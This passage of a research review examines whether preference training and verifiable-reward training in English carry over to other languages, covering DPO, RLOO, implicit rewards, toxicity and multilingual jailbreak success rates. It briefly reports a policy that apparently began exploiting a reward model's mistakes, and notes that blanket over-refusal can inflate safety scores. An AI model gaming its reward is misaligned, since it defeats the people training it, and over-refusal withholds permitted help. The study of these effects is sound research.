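Best-of-n with English-trained reward models also works for larger policies. Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation*, tested six policies with 8B to 72B parameters in nine languages, including Hindi, Punjabi and Telugu. When a 2B reward model chose from 100 answers, every policy's win rate against a single answer exceeded its loss rate by at least 20 points, and the margin was over 35 points for both Llama-3 policies. These margins are averages across languages, including English. However, an 8B reward model brought almost no gain to Qwen-2.5 72B.

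Some of this improvement may have little to do with English preferences. On open-ended prompts, Gupta and Srikumar also got better results by picking the answer that was most predictable under a pretrained model with no preference training. On translated mathematics and programming prompts, only the reward models helped consistently, so something learned in English reward training seems to have carried over to those prompts.

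*CROCO* extends the approach to DPO. Zhang and colleagues translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The policies EuroLLM-9B and Tiny Aya, a 3B model, each generated 64 answers to every prompt in every language. Skywork, the reward model with English-only preference training described in the previous section, scored the answers.

For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the answer scoring closest to two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one. For example, if the scores averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the rejected answer would be the one scoring closest to 4. Earlier work in English had found that such an answer makes a better contrast than the lowest-scoring one.

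Zhang and colleagues expected this to work across languages because DPO needs only the ranking of answers within a language. The average score for EuroLLM's answers varied by at most 0.9 points between languages, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 6 within a language.

They compared DPO with two kinds of SFT, one on translated answers and one on the policy's own highest-scoring answers. The table shows the average change on EuroEval, a set of tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning, after training on all seven languages together:

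| Training | EuroLLM-9B | Tiny Aya 3B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on translated answers | −6.3 | −7.5 |
| SFT on highest-scoring answers | 0.0 | −7.4 |
| DPO on scored pairs | +0.4 | +0.1 |

DPO did much better than SFT, but mainly because SFT damaged the models so much. Zhang and colleagues argue that translation errors are less likely to spoil a ranking than an answer the model has to imitate. Their SFT runs also used a learning rate 40 times higher than their DPO runs, so SFT may have done more harm partly because it changed the models more.

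The gains were larger on open-ended prompts. Two language models, Qwen3.6 and Magistral, compared each DPO-trained policy with its starting model on coding, creative writing and mathematics. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length:

| Policy | Judge | Average over seven languages | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | Qwen3.6 | 56.2% | 53.8% (Danish), 58.4% (Dutch) |
| EuroLLM-9B | Magistral | 54.2% | 51.1% (Danish), 56.9% (English) |
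| Tiny Aya 3B | Qwen3.6 | 61.0% | 55.5% (English), 66.3% (Dutch) |
| Tiny Aya 3B | Magistral | 51.8% | 47.4% (English), 54.9% (Spanish) |

The two judges give very different leads for Tiny Aya, and random errors would explain only part of the difference. Magistral is the less accurate judge, with 78.9% on *M-RewardBench* against 90.8% for Qwen3.6, and random errors pull win rates towards 50%. If a judge is right with probability a, its errors multiply the true lead by 2a − 1, which is 0.58 for Magistral and 0.82 for Qwen3.6. Leads measured with Magistral should therefore be about 0.7 times as large as those measured with Qwen3.6. For EuroLLM, the lead was 6.2 points with Qwen3.6, which would shrink to 4.4 with Magistral, close to the measured 4.2. For Tiny Aya, the lead was 11.0 points with Qwen3.6, which would shrink to 7.8, but the lead measured with Magistral was only 1.8.

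Random error therefore doesn't explain the disagreement. Qwen3.6 may share some preferences with the Skywork reward model, since both are built on Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues had no human ratings that could resolve the disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM separately on Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, which have much less text available. The DPO-trained models beat the starting model in all four languages, with the highest win rates in Galician and Welsh. This is the best sign so far that an English-trained reward model can help in lower-resource languages, although the study did not directly measure how well the reward model ranks answers in each language.

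Training EuroLLM on its own answers made less difference than the researchers suggest when they conclude that on-policy data is essential. When they repeated the experiment with Tiny Aya's answers instead, the average EuroEval gain after DPO on all seven languages fell only from 0.4 points to 0.2.

### When the policy has to transfer as well

Parts of *CROCO* do require the policy to transfer. After DPO on the seven languages, EuroLLM also improved in three languages that were not in the preference training, gaining 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish. Scores rose on only 7 of the 11 tests in these languages. The gains are tiny, but the average gain in the languages used for DPO was only 0.4 points. All three languages have close relatives in the training data, such as Danish and Spanish.

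Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM with DPO on English prompts alone. This raised its EuroEval scores in the six other languages by an average of 0.38 points, compared with 0.85 when it trained on prompts in the test language. The difference comes entirely from Italian, where the score on a single test rose from 52.6 to 62.0. In the other five languages, English-only training raised scores slightly more, by an average of 0.6 points compared with 0.3. These results show no clear sign that the policy needed prompts in the target language, but the gains are so small that a modest benefit would be easy to miss.

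### Can a policy label its own answers?

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as an implicit reward model, so developers may not need a separate one. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, used an 8B Llama model that had gone through DPO on English preferences. They scored an answer by how much this training had changed its probability:

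score = β × log(probability after DPO / probability before DPO)

With β = 0.1, an answer that became twice as likely scores about 0.07, and one that became half as likely scores about −0.07. English preference training made good answers more likely relative to bad ones, so the score should reflect what the model learned about answer quality.

They translated 3,000 prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French, and the model wrote ten answers to each. To score a Spanish answer, they combined it with the English version of the prompt, plus an instruction to reply in Spanish. They subtracted a penalty for length, because training otherwise pushed the model toward longer and longer answers. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair for DPO on the Spanish prompt, and repeated the process with the improved model.

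They compared this with two other ways of scoring. The table averages the four non-English languages. Agreement is the share of 100 pairs per language on which the score and GPT-4o preferred the same answer, and the last column gives the change in win rate against GPT-4 Turbo after one round, adjusted for length:

| What the model scores | Agreement with GPT-4o | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
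| English prompt, original answer | 65% | +4.5 |
| Target-language prompt, original answer | 56% | +1.5 |
| English prompt, answer translated into English | 47% | −3.7 |

Keeping the prompt in English worked best, presumably because the model had learned its preferences from English prompts. Translating the answers made results worse, because the score depends on the probability of the exact words and the model's own translation changes them. An explicit reward model trained on human votes agreed with GPT-4o 62% of the time, which is too close to 65% to tell the two apart with so few pairs.

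With target-language prompts, the benefit seemed to depend on how well the model already knew the language. The win rate rose by 4.1 points in French, 1.3 in Spanish and 0.5 in Russian, and didn't rise in German. The model's starting win rates were in the same order. But the comparison covers only four languages, with starting win rates between 10.2% and 11.6%, so other differences between the languages could explain the pattern. With English prompts, the pattern disappeared, and Spanish gained the least.

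A separate experiment on lower-resource languages is better evidence that proficiency matters, even with English prompts. After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.3% to 23.2% in Thai and from 2.95% to 7.85% in Bengali, but only from 2.6% to 3.2% in Swahili. A model with poor Swahili may score Swahili answers badly, and it also has only its own ten poor answers to choose from. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Scoring is probably part of the problem, since *Relic* (2025) reports that even dedicated reward models trained on high-resource languages are often unreliable in low-resource Indic languages.

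*CROCO* reports a much less favourable result for this method. Zhang and colleagues tested an existing 8B model trained with it. On EuroEval, that model scored below both of their starting models, EuroLLM and Tiny Aya, in German, English, Spanish and French, by as much as 10 points. They did not apply the method to either starting model, so the low scores may simply reflect a weaker base model.

Yang and colleagues' main experiment also contains evidence about policies. DPO on English preferences alone raised the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate from 9.0% to 17.2% in English and from an average of 4.7% to 11.0% in Spanish, Russian, German and French. Two rounds of training on prompts in all five languages then raised that average to 17.5%, so about half of the total improvement in the four other languages came from preference training in English alone.

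## Does a preference-trained policy improve in languages left out of its training?

In most experiments, a preference-trained policy improves in languages left out of its training. Training only on English preferences usually improves the policy in other languages, though by less than it could. In the largest study, training on five languages with RLOO helped 18 other languages at least as much as training on all of them did. Most of the weak results come from experiments that used DPO or tested Swahili.

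### One reward model, four sets of languages

Dang and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and changed only the languages in which the policy trained. They started from Aya 23 8B, a model with SFT in 23 languages but no preference training. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages and built four training sets:

- English only, with 50,000 prompts
- English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, with 10,000 prompts each
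- all 23 languages, with about 2,200 prompts each
- all 23 languages, with 10,000 prompts each (230,000 in total)

The first three sets are the same size, so differences in their results should come from the mix of languages. One policy was trained on each set with DPO and another with RLOO. GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's answers with the original model's on 200 open-ended prompts per language. Ties were allowed, so the table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points. There are 22 left-out languages in the first row and 18 in the second.

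| Training data | DPO, English | DPO, left-out languages | RLOO, English | RLOO, left-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | +18.5 | +2.0 | +9.0 | +7.3 |
| Five languages | +22.0 | +3.8 | +25.0 | +19.4 |

With 200 prompts, the margin of error is about 13 points for a single language and at least about 3 points for an average over 18 or 22 languages. The 2.0 points for English-only DPO could therefore be chance, but the 7.3 points for RLOO probably aren't.

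Summarisation gives stronger evidence that English training helps in other languages. Averaged over 15 languages, the English-only RLOO policy led the original model by 22.2 points. That average includes English, but even if the policy had won every English comparison, its average lead in the other 14 languages would be at least 16.6 points. The English-only DPO policy led by 10.9 points, but answer length may have helped DPO, because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. Summaries from the best DPO policy averaged 234 tokens, compared with 138 for the original model and 171 for the best RLOO policy.

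So the claim that policies gain nothing outside their training languages is false.

### How much of the gain does the policy keep?

The policies trained on 230,000 prompts provide a denominator for the share of gain kept, because Dang and colleagues report their results in every language:

| Training data and method | Gain in left-out languages | Gain in the same languages after training on all 23 | Share of gain kept |
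|---|---|---|---|
| English only, DPO | 2.0 | 10.6 | 0.19 |
| English only, RLOO | 7.3 | 16.3 | 0.45 |
| Five languages, DPO | 3.8 | 10.3 | 0.37 |
| Five languages, RLOO | 19.4 | 15.5 | 1.25 |

Training on English alone achieved less than half of the available gain with either method, which supports Dang and colleagues' conclusion that policies need multilingual preference data. But the RLOO results are evidence against the stricter claim that a policy needs prompts in the target language. The five-language RLOO policy did at least as well in the 18 left-out languages as a policy trained on 10,000 prompts in each of them.

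It's less clear that training on five languages made gains transfer better. The five-language RLOO policy also did better in English than the English-only policy, though it trained on only a fifth as many English prompts. Its gain in the left-out languages was 0.78 times its gain in English, compared with 0.81 for the English-only policy. The English figures are noisy, but they suggest that the five-language data produced a better policy across languages. Bajpai and colleagues warned that such a general improvement can look like better transfer.

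After English-only training, DPO had the larger gain in English and RLOO had the larger gain in other languages. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the DPO policy led by 9.0 points in English, while the RLOO policy led by 4.0 points on average across all 23 languages.

Dang and colleagues credit RLOO's use of on-policy data. That may be right, but the training settings also differed. DPO's learning rate was a tenth of RLOO's, and its penalty for moving away from the starting model was 0.5, compared with 0.01 for RLOO. The penalties aren't strictly comparable because the two methods use different reward scales, but RLOO's settings probably let the policy change more.

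### From five languages to 23

Adding more languages helped in some cases. The next table averages over all the languages tested, including those in the training data:

| Training data | DPO, open-ended | RLOO, open-ended | DPO, summaries | RLOO, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 prompts | +2.7 | +7.5 | +10.9 | +22.2 |
| Five languages, 50,000 | +4.7 | +18.6 | +7.1 | +34.9 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | +9.9 | +16.0 | +12.1 | +45.4 |
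| 23 languages, 230,000 | +11.2 | +16.4 | +19.2 | +42.2 |

On open-ended prompts, RLOO stopped improving after five training languages, though the drop from 18.6 to 16.0 is too small to count as a loss. In summarisation, the same RLOO policies gained another 10.5 points when the number of training languages rose from five to 23, and DPO improved on both tasks. So five languages isn't a general limit, even for this one base model.

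Training on a language also didn't guarantee improvement in that language. The DPO policy trained on 230,000 prompts, 10,000 of them Spanish, lost to the original model by 10.5 points in Spanish but beat it by 25.5 points in Hindi.

The largest RLOO run's performance fell sharply after half a pass through the data, so the table shows its best checkpoint. Dang and colleagues suggest that the policy had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and that training on 23 languages with more prompts in each gave it more mistakes to exploit.

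The number of languages may not have caused the collapse, though. The largest run collapsed after half a pass through its 230,000 prompts, or 115,000 prompts. The smaller runs ended after two passes through 50,000 prompts, or 100,000 in total, so they may have stopped before reaching the point of collapse.

### How far can we trust the design?

The reward model was already good in many languages, agreeing with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.3% of answer pairs across the 23 languages and on 87.9% in English. "English-only" therefore describes only the policy's training data, which makes the experiment a fairly clean test of whether the policy transfers. But the benefit of adding languages may depend on whether the reward model can score them. If it had judged Turkish or Vietnamese badly, the five-language policy might have done worse.

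In each non-English DPO pair, Command R+ wrote one answer directly in the target language, while the other was machine-translated from an English answer by Command. The reward model ranked the translated answer as worse 91% of the time. DPO on these pairs therefore partly trained the policy to avoid translationese, which English pairs can't do. This could explain some of DPO's improvement as languages were added, but not RLOO's jump at five languages, because RLOO trained on the policy's own answers.

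All the win rates are based on GPT-4 Turbo's judgments, with no human ratings. Since the reward model usually agreed with GPT-4 Turbo, training for a high reward was close to training for a high win rate, and the gains may look larger than people would find them. This should matter less for the share of the gain kept, because it would inflate both the numerator and the denominator. The open-ended test prompts were translations from English, chosen to avoid cultural and geographic references, so they don't show whether a policy improved on country-specific questions.

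### Translation into other languages

Translation offers a second test, with a different kind of reward model. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF*, trained a reward model to prefer human translations to those of their own SFT model, then used it to improve that SFT model by reinforcement learning. In the transfer experiment, they trained on translation from English into one language and tested translation from English into others. Two judges compared the result with the SFT model: GPT-4, and COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. The table gives wins minus losses:

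| Test language | Trained on Chinese, GPT-4 | Trained on Chinese, COMET | Trained on Arabic, GPT-4 | Trained on Arabic, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | +9.7 | +22.0 | +5.2 | +18.0 |
| Spanish | +4.5 | +18.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Russian | +14.5 | +5.0 | +7.8 | +13.0 |
| Arabic | +20.8 | +16.0 | – | – |
| Chinese | – | – | 0.0 | −16.0 |

Training on Chinese helped in all four other languages according to both judges. Training on Arabic helped in French and Russian but not in Spanish, and it made Chinese translations worse according to COMET. The figures appear to come from about 200 sentences per language, so many of the smaller differences could be chance.

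Training on Chinese even seems to have worked better than training on the test languages. In a separate experiment on five languages, preference training changed GPT-4's verdict by about −8 points in French, +1 in Spanish, +2.5 in Russian and +11 in Arabic, averaged over two test sets. All four changes are below the gains from training on Chinese.

The likely reason is poor preference data. The human translations came from United Nations documents, and only 50% of the French ones and 54% of the Spanish ones scored higher on COMET than the SFT model's output, so Xu and colleagues had to relabel the pairs using COMET scores. Good preference data in one language can apparently help more than bad data in the language you want to improve, as Hong and colleagues found for reward models. Every task here began with an English text, so some of the improvement may come from how the policy handles English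 rather than from better writing in the other language.

### Toxic text

English training also transfers well when it aims to stop a model from doing something. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each containing a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same text. They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts likely to produce toxic text, in 17 languages, and sampled 25 short continuations of each.

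The chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. It fell from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 8B and from 56.8% to 23.2% in Aya 23 8B. The proportionally smaller drops in the larger models may reflect the training method, which adjusted less than 2% of their parameters. Li and colleagues trained no models on toxic and harmless pairs in the other languages, so we can't calculate what share of the gain from such training these models achieved without it.

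They also looked for the cause inside mGPT and found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that contribute to toxic text. Some of these promote words for the same toxic concept in several languages. Directly reducing the activity of all 36 lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO on English text had also reduced the activity of these neurons in every language. This is good evidence that English training changed something the languages share, although the analysis covers only one small model.

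Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Across languages, the fall in toxicity correlated at 0.73 with how well the model's internal representations matched sentences to their English translations.

The training also raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model, by 13 to 37%, which suggests less fluent writing. In the published examples, the trained mGPT continues hateful prompts in English and Spanish as though they were quotations in a news report. This change of style lowers toxicity but doesn't show that the model writes better Spanish.

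### Refusing harmful requests

The results are more uneven when a policy has to refuse harmful requests. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested them in ten languages. They used DPO as a baseline for their own method. The table shows how DPO changed the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that did not get a safe answer. The five left-out languages are Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai and Javanese.

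| Model and test | Arabic and Bengali (trained) | Five left-out languages | Swahili (left out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MultiJail | 12.7 → 5.4 | 20.8 → 3.6 | 69.5 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 11.9 → 5.3 | 12.3 → 1.8 | 65.2 → 68.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 17.5 → 12.2 | 13.4 → 12.3 | 94.9 → 94.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 17.6 → 11.9 | 14.2 → 11.0 | 97.2 → 97.8 |

Llama improved even more in the five left-out languages than in Arabic and Bengali, while Qwen3 improved less in them. Llama's gains may come partly from a less targeted change to the model, since its average score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48.2% to 41.5%, while Qwen3's rose slightly. The safety tests contain only harmful requests, so a policy that refused more requests of every kind would also look safer.

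In Swahili, DPO lowered Llama's attack success rate by 16 points on MultiJail but not on PKU-SafeRLHF, and it didn't help Qwen3 on either test. Qin and colleagues count unintelligible answers as failures, and Qwen3 failed largely because it struggled to write Swahili. After training with one version of their method, Qwen3 still failed on 63.8% of the Swahili requests in MultiJail, but only 6.7% of its answers were unsafe. Most of Llama's failures were unsafe answers.

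Training on Swahili doesn't reliably help either. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 translated preference pairs in each of seven languages, including Swahili. On MultiJail, DPO reduced the attack success rate from 52.4% to 15.9% in Korean but only from 37.8% to 37.1% in Swahili. Swahili did improve on a second test, from 48.6% to 18.2%. *The Language Barrier* (2024) likewise reports that safety training in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement, while training in high-resource languages reduced harmful answers. When training on a language helps so little, a poor result without that training isn't good evidence that transfer failed.

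A policy can also improve in Swahili without training on it. Zhao and colleagues propose a method, MPO, that measures how much more probable a safe answer is than an unsafe one for the original model in English, then trains the model to show the same difference in other languages. When Qin and colleagues applied MPO to Llama 3 with their four training languages, the attack success rate in Swahili on MultiJail fell from 69.5% to 14.9%.

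The paper's own method reduced the rate to 4.1%. It gives one copy of the model the English version of a request and tells it to reason in English. It then trains a second copy, which sees only the translated request, to match the first copy's word probabilities. In Swahili, training on the second copy's own answers (on-policy data) was only slightly better than training on the first copy's answers, which left a rate of 6.0%.

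Zhao and colleagues' measurements also bear on whether judging transfers better than writing. Before their training, Llama 3.1's average difference in log-probability per token between safe and unsafe answers was 1.58 in English but only 0.05 in Swahili. The model would therefore have been very weak at distinguishing safe from unsafe Swahili answers if used as an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model might have done better, but they didn't train one.

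### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains a reward model and a policy on the same languages and tests both in the same left-out languages. A fair comparison would start both from the same model and use the same preference pairs. It would also need a second reward model and a second policy trained on the left-out languages, to show how much each could have gained. Dang and colleagues used one reward model throughout, and Xu and colleagues don't report how accurately their reward model judged translations into other languages. Results from training with verifiable rewards don't allow this comparison either, because that training uses no learned reward model.

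The Llama model that Yang and colleagues trained with DPO on English preferences comes closest to a direct comparison, because they used it both to write answers and to score them. As a policy, it improved about three-quarters as much in four other languages as it did in English. When it scored answers to prompts in those languages, it agreed with GPT-4o only slightly more often than chance. Without a matching figure for English, we can't tell how much worse its scoring was in those languages, but nothing in this case suggests that the scorer transferred better than the policy.

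## Do policies transfer better when the reward is an automatic check?

Policies trained with an automatic check keep most of their gains in other languages. In the largest study, training on English puzzles produced about three-quarters of the gain that training in the test language would have produced, though only about half in Swahili. Writing in the user's language transfers much less reliably, and some training runs badly damaged skills the model already had.

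### What an automatic check rules out

With a verifiable reward, the policy works through a problem and puts its final answer in a fixed format. A program extracts the answer and compares it with the known one, such as 51, which is the same in English and Swahili.

In experiments with reward models, the reward model may score answers incorrectly in a training language, and the judge that compares the finished policies may score answers incorrectly in a test language. An automatic check removes both sources of error, so poor transfer suggests a problem with the policy or with the translation of the prompts.

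An automatic check still has to extract and parse the answer, so a correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Number formats also differ between languages (in German, 1.500 usually means fifteen hundred). In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. After SFT, about a quarter of the answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, and reinforcement learning with an automatic check cut this to 2.5%. Part of a gain in accuracy can therefore come from learning the format, and that skill probably transfers easily to other languages.

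An automatic check is also a poor guide to writing quality. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared the two kinds of reward across tasks rather than languages. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics performance almost as much as training on mathematics with a check. But on open-ended tasks, gains from a check levelled off whichever prompts were used, and further improvement required a reward model.

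### Eleven training languages compared

Dobler and colleagues trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families. They trained each model in a separate run for each of 11 languages, and in one more run on a mixture of all 11. Every run had 500 steps of 64 prompts, or 32,000 prompts.

The prompts were puzzles, such as small sudokus, syllogisms and sums with fractions, that a program generated from templates. Training used 62 kinds of puzzle, and another 30 were used only for testing. The program made a puzzle harder when the model got more than 70% of recent attempts right, and could make it easier when the model got less than 10% right.

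A correct answer earned one point, plus half a point for the right format and half a point for reasoning in the rewarded language. A wrong answer earned nothing. The rewarded language was English in some runs and the language of the prompt in others.

The table uses the runs that rewarded English reasoning. It shows the gain on new examples of the training puzzles, in percentage points, averaged across the nine models. The shares of the gain kept are in brackets.

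| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the best other language | Trained on the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 21.8 (0.85) | Spanish, 24.6 (0.96) | 25.6 |
| German | 22.9 (0.87) | Spanish, 24.7 (0.94) | 26.4 |
| Japanese | 21.5 (0.80) | Chinese, 24.6 (0.92) | 26.8 |
| Spanish | 22.7 (0.83) | French, 24.5 (0.89) | 27.5 |
| Russian | 21.1 (0.78) | Spanish, 23.4 (0.87) | 26.9 |
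| Thai | 22.6 (0.79) | Spanish, 24.2 (0.85) | 28.6 |
| Bengali | 22.7 (0.74) | Telugu, 25.6 (0.83) | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 20.5 (0.75) | Russian, 22.6 (0.82) | 27.5 |
| Telugu | 18.9 (0.61) | Bengali, 23.1 (0.74) | 31.2 |
| Swahili | 17.3 (0.54) | Telugu, 20.5 (0.64) | 32.2 |

Training on English kept an average of 0.75 of the available gain, compared with 0.78 across all 110 pairings of two different languages. The worst pairing, English to Swahili, kept more than half. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, English-only training with RLOO and a reward model kept 0.45. But the models and tasks were so different that the automatic check may not be the reason for the higher share.

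English was never the best source language. The best source was often a related or neighbouring language, such as Spanish for French or Telugu for Bengali, but Spanish was also best for Thai. The margins are small, and picking the best of ten sources after seeing the results favours lucky runs.

Swahili and Telugu have low shares because they gained less from training on other languages and more than any other language from training on their own prompts. Swahili was also the weakest source language, and training on it produced 0.70 of the available gain on average. Automatic difficulty adjustment may have contributed, since a model that struggles with Swahili prompts would have spent more of its training on easy puzzles.

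Training on the mixture of all 11 languages did worse in every language than training on that language alone, by between 2.1 points in English and 11.5 in Swahili. Roughly 2,900 of the mixture's prompts were in Swahili, but the gain in Swahili was 20.7 points, hardly more than the 20.5 from training on Telugu, so a small amount of target-language data doesn't necessarily help much.

Results also differed widely between models, and the averages give a lot of weight to models with little earlier training, which gained the most. For Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through extensive post-training, English training kept about 0.61 of the available gain on average, and only 0.31 in Swahili (6.8 of 22.0 points).

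### New kinds of puzzle

The training language mattered less on the 30 kinds of puzzle left out of training. Gains were smaller, mostly between 6 and 11 points, but training on English gave about 93% of the gain from training on the test language. For Swahili, the share was 80% (5.9 of 7.4 points), higher than on the kinds of puzzle used in training. Training on Thai even improved results in French slightly more than training on French did (9.4 versus 8.7 points).

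On the familiar puzzles, much of the advantage of training in the target language may therefore come from practicing those puzzles in that language. The more general improvement seems to depend less on language.

Dobler and colleagues kept Italian, Korean and Portuguese out of training. On the new kinds of puzzle, the models trained on the mixture gained 8.7 to 9.7 points in these languages, compared with an average of 8.3 in the 11 training languages. That is good evidence of transfer to unseen languages, but all three have plenty of text available for pretraining.

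Gains on school-level mathematics transferred almost completely. Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained, improved by 61.0 points in the language of its training prompts and by 59.9 points in other languages. But it started at only about 17%, so it probably learned a lot about how to present answers as well as about mathematics.

### When training damaged other skills

Some runs made the model much worse at tasks outside the training set. The table shows changes in percentage points for Qwen3-4B, again with English reasoning rewarded. The "English-content" puzzles involve tasks such as sorting English words or finding anagrams of them, even when the instructions are in another language.

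| Training prompts | Hard mathematics, average of 18 languages | English-content puzzles, English instructions | English-content puzzles, Swahili instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −4.2 | +2.2 | +6.8 |
| Russian | −27.9 | +5.5 | +9.9 |
| Swahili | −25.5 | −19.2 | +6.6 |
| All 11 languages | −22.4 | +4.5 | +2.6 |

Qwen3-4B started at about 38% on hard mathematics and lost most of that ability after training on Russian prompts. It lost even more, 36.2 points, when the questions were in English. The model still improved on the training puzzles and on English-content puzzles, so a test limited to those would have missed this loss.

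The damage on English-content puzzles appeared only in the post-trained Qwen3 models, and only after training on Swahili or Telugu. The damage on hard mathematics appeared after training on many languages. English prompts mostly prevented it, but including English as one of 11 languages was not enough to protect Qwen3-4B.

The pretrained-only Qwen3 models improved on hard mathematics, including in languages other than the training language. The models that got worse had more room to decline, because earlier post-training had already made them good at hard mathematics. Dobler and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They suggest that such a penalty might have reduced the declines, though it could also have reduced the gains.

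Each configuration was run only once. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one SFT run on Greek with three random seeds, the scores differed by up to 7.7 points, so small differences between training languages could be chance. A drop of 20 points or more that recurs across many training languages is harder to attribute to chance.

One way to keep English in the training is to mix it into the prompts. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) turned English medical and cybersecurity texts into multiple-choice questions, some of which combined English with the target language. Training on these mixed-language questions gave better average results in the target languages than training on questions in one language, or on a set where each question was in one of two languages. Performance in English stayed about the same.

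### Solving the problem and writing in the right language

The gains above come from models that Dobler and colleagues rewarded for reasoning in English. Such a model has to understand a Korean or Swahili prompt, but it can do most of its reasoning in English and then give a short answer. Its success therefore isn't evidence that it can reason or write well in Korean or Swahili.

The runs that rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language are a better test of this. On prompts in their training language, these models reasoned in that language 94.9% of the time. On prompts in an unseen language, models trained on a single language reasoned in the prompt's language only 35.0% of the time, in their training language 51.0% of the time, and in English 9.0% of the time. For example, a model trained to reason in Russian might reason in Russian when given a Korean prompt.

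If every training prompt is in Russian, the rules "reason in Russian" and "reason in the language of the prompt" earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours the second. With prompts in 11 languages, only the second rule earns the reward on every prompt. The models trained on the mixture consistently matched the prompt's language, including in the three languages left out of training.

Models rewarded for reasoning in the user's language were less accurate than those rewarded for reasoning in English, by 1.3 to 4.1 points on training languages, depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. In a few cases the loss was severe. Gemma 3 1B, trained on Swahili prompts, got worse at easy mathematics when the reward favoured Swahili reasoning, but improved substantially when it favoured English.

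The comparison covers only models that already used the target language in at least 2.5% of their reasoning, because reinforcement learning cannot reward reasoning in a language the model never uses. For most of the post-trained Qwen3 models, Chinese was the only target language that met this threshold.

### Why reasoning drifts into English

If the reward ignores language, a policy can drift into English even when all its training prompts are in another language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) measured this by training three small models with GRPO on a set of school mathematics problems, translated into five languages. The table shows some of the results on test problems in the training language:

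| Model | Training language | Accuracy | Words in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Japanese | 7.2% → 52.6% | 86.2% → 2.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

OLMo 2, which was pretrained mostly on English, switched to English in all five languages. Llama and Qwen did not switch in Chinese or Japanese, and mostly did not in Korean. Of the two languages with less text available, Llama switched in one and Qwen in the other.

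GRPO can cause this drift even when the reward doesn't favor English. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a Ukrainian prompt, six in Ukrainian and two in English. Two of the Ukrainian answers and both English answers are correct. Half the answers are right, so GRPO assigns +1 to each correct answer and −1 to each wrong one. The English answers total +2 and the Ukrainian ones −2. The update therefore makes English more likely, the next batch contains more English answers, and the process repeats.

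Harder problems strengthen the effect, because the model's advantage in English grows. When Qwen trained on the Korean school problems alone, 94.0% of its words on the school-level test were Korean. Adding harder problems to training cut that share to 14.5%, while its accuracy on a harder test rose from 27.1% to 46.7%.

But a policy can improve without switching. Llama gained 16.3 points in Thai while still writing mostly in Thai. In Ukrainian, less random sampling kept Llama from switching, as did training on a mixture of Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English. In both cases it wrote about 80% of its words in Ukrainian and gained about 10 points, compared with 17 when it switched to English. An explicit reward for staying in Ukrainian also prevented the switch, again with a smaller gain in accuracy. Training on a mixture of only Ukrainian and Korean didn't prevent it.

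The Greek study suggests that drift also depends on which language the model reasons in before reinforcement learning. The original models never reasoned in Greek, even on Greek questions. After SFT on Greek reasoning, they used the language of the question about 98% of the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy but not the use of Greek, and the model still reasoned in Greek 98.2% of the time. If the model almost never reasons in English on Greek questions, reinforcement learning has few English successes to reinforce. The model was also much larger than those in the earlier study, which may also have helped prevent drift.

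### Reinforcement learning against imitation

Gains from reinforcement learning usually transfer better than gains from SFT. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on mathematics problems in English, Chinese or German, using either SFT or GRPO. They tested it on school mathematics in ten languages. Because they trained separately on Chinese and German, the share of gain kept follows from their results:

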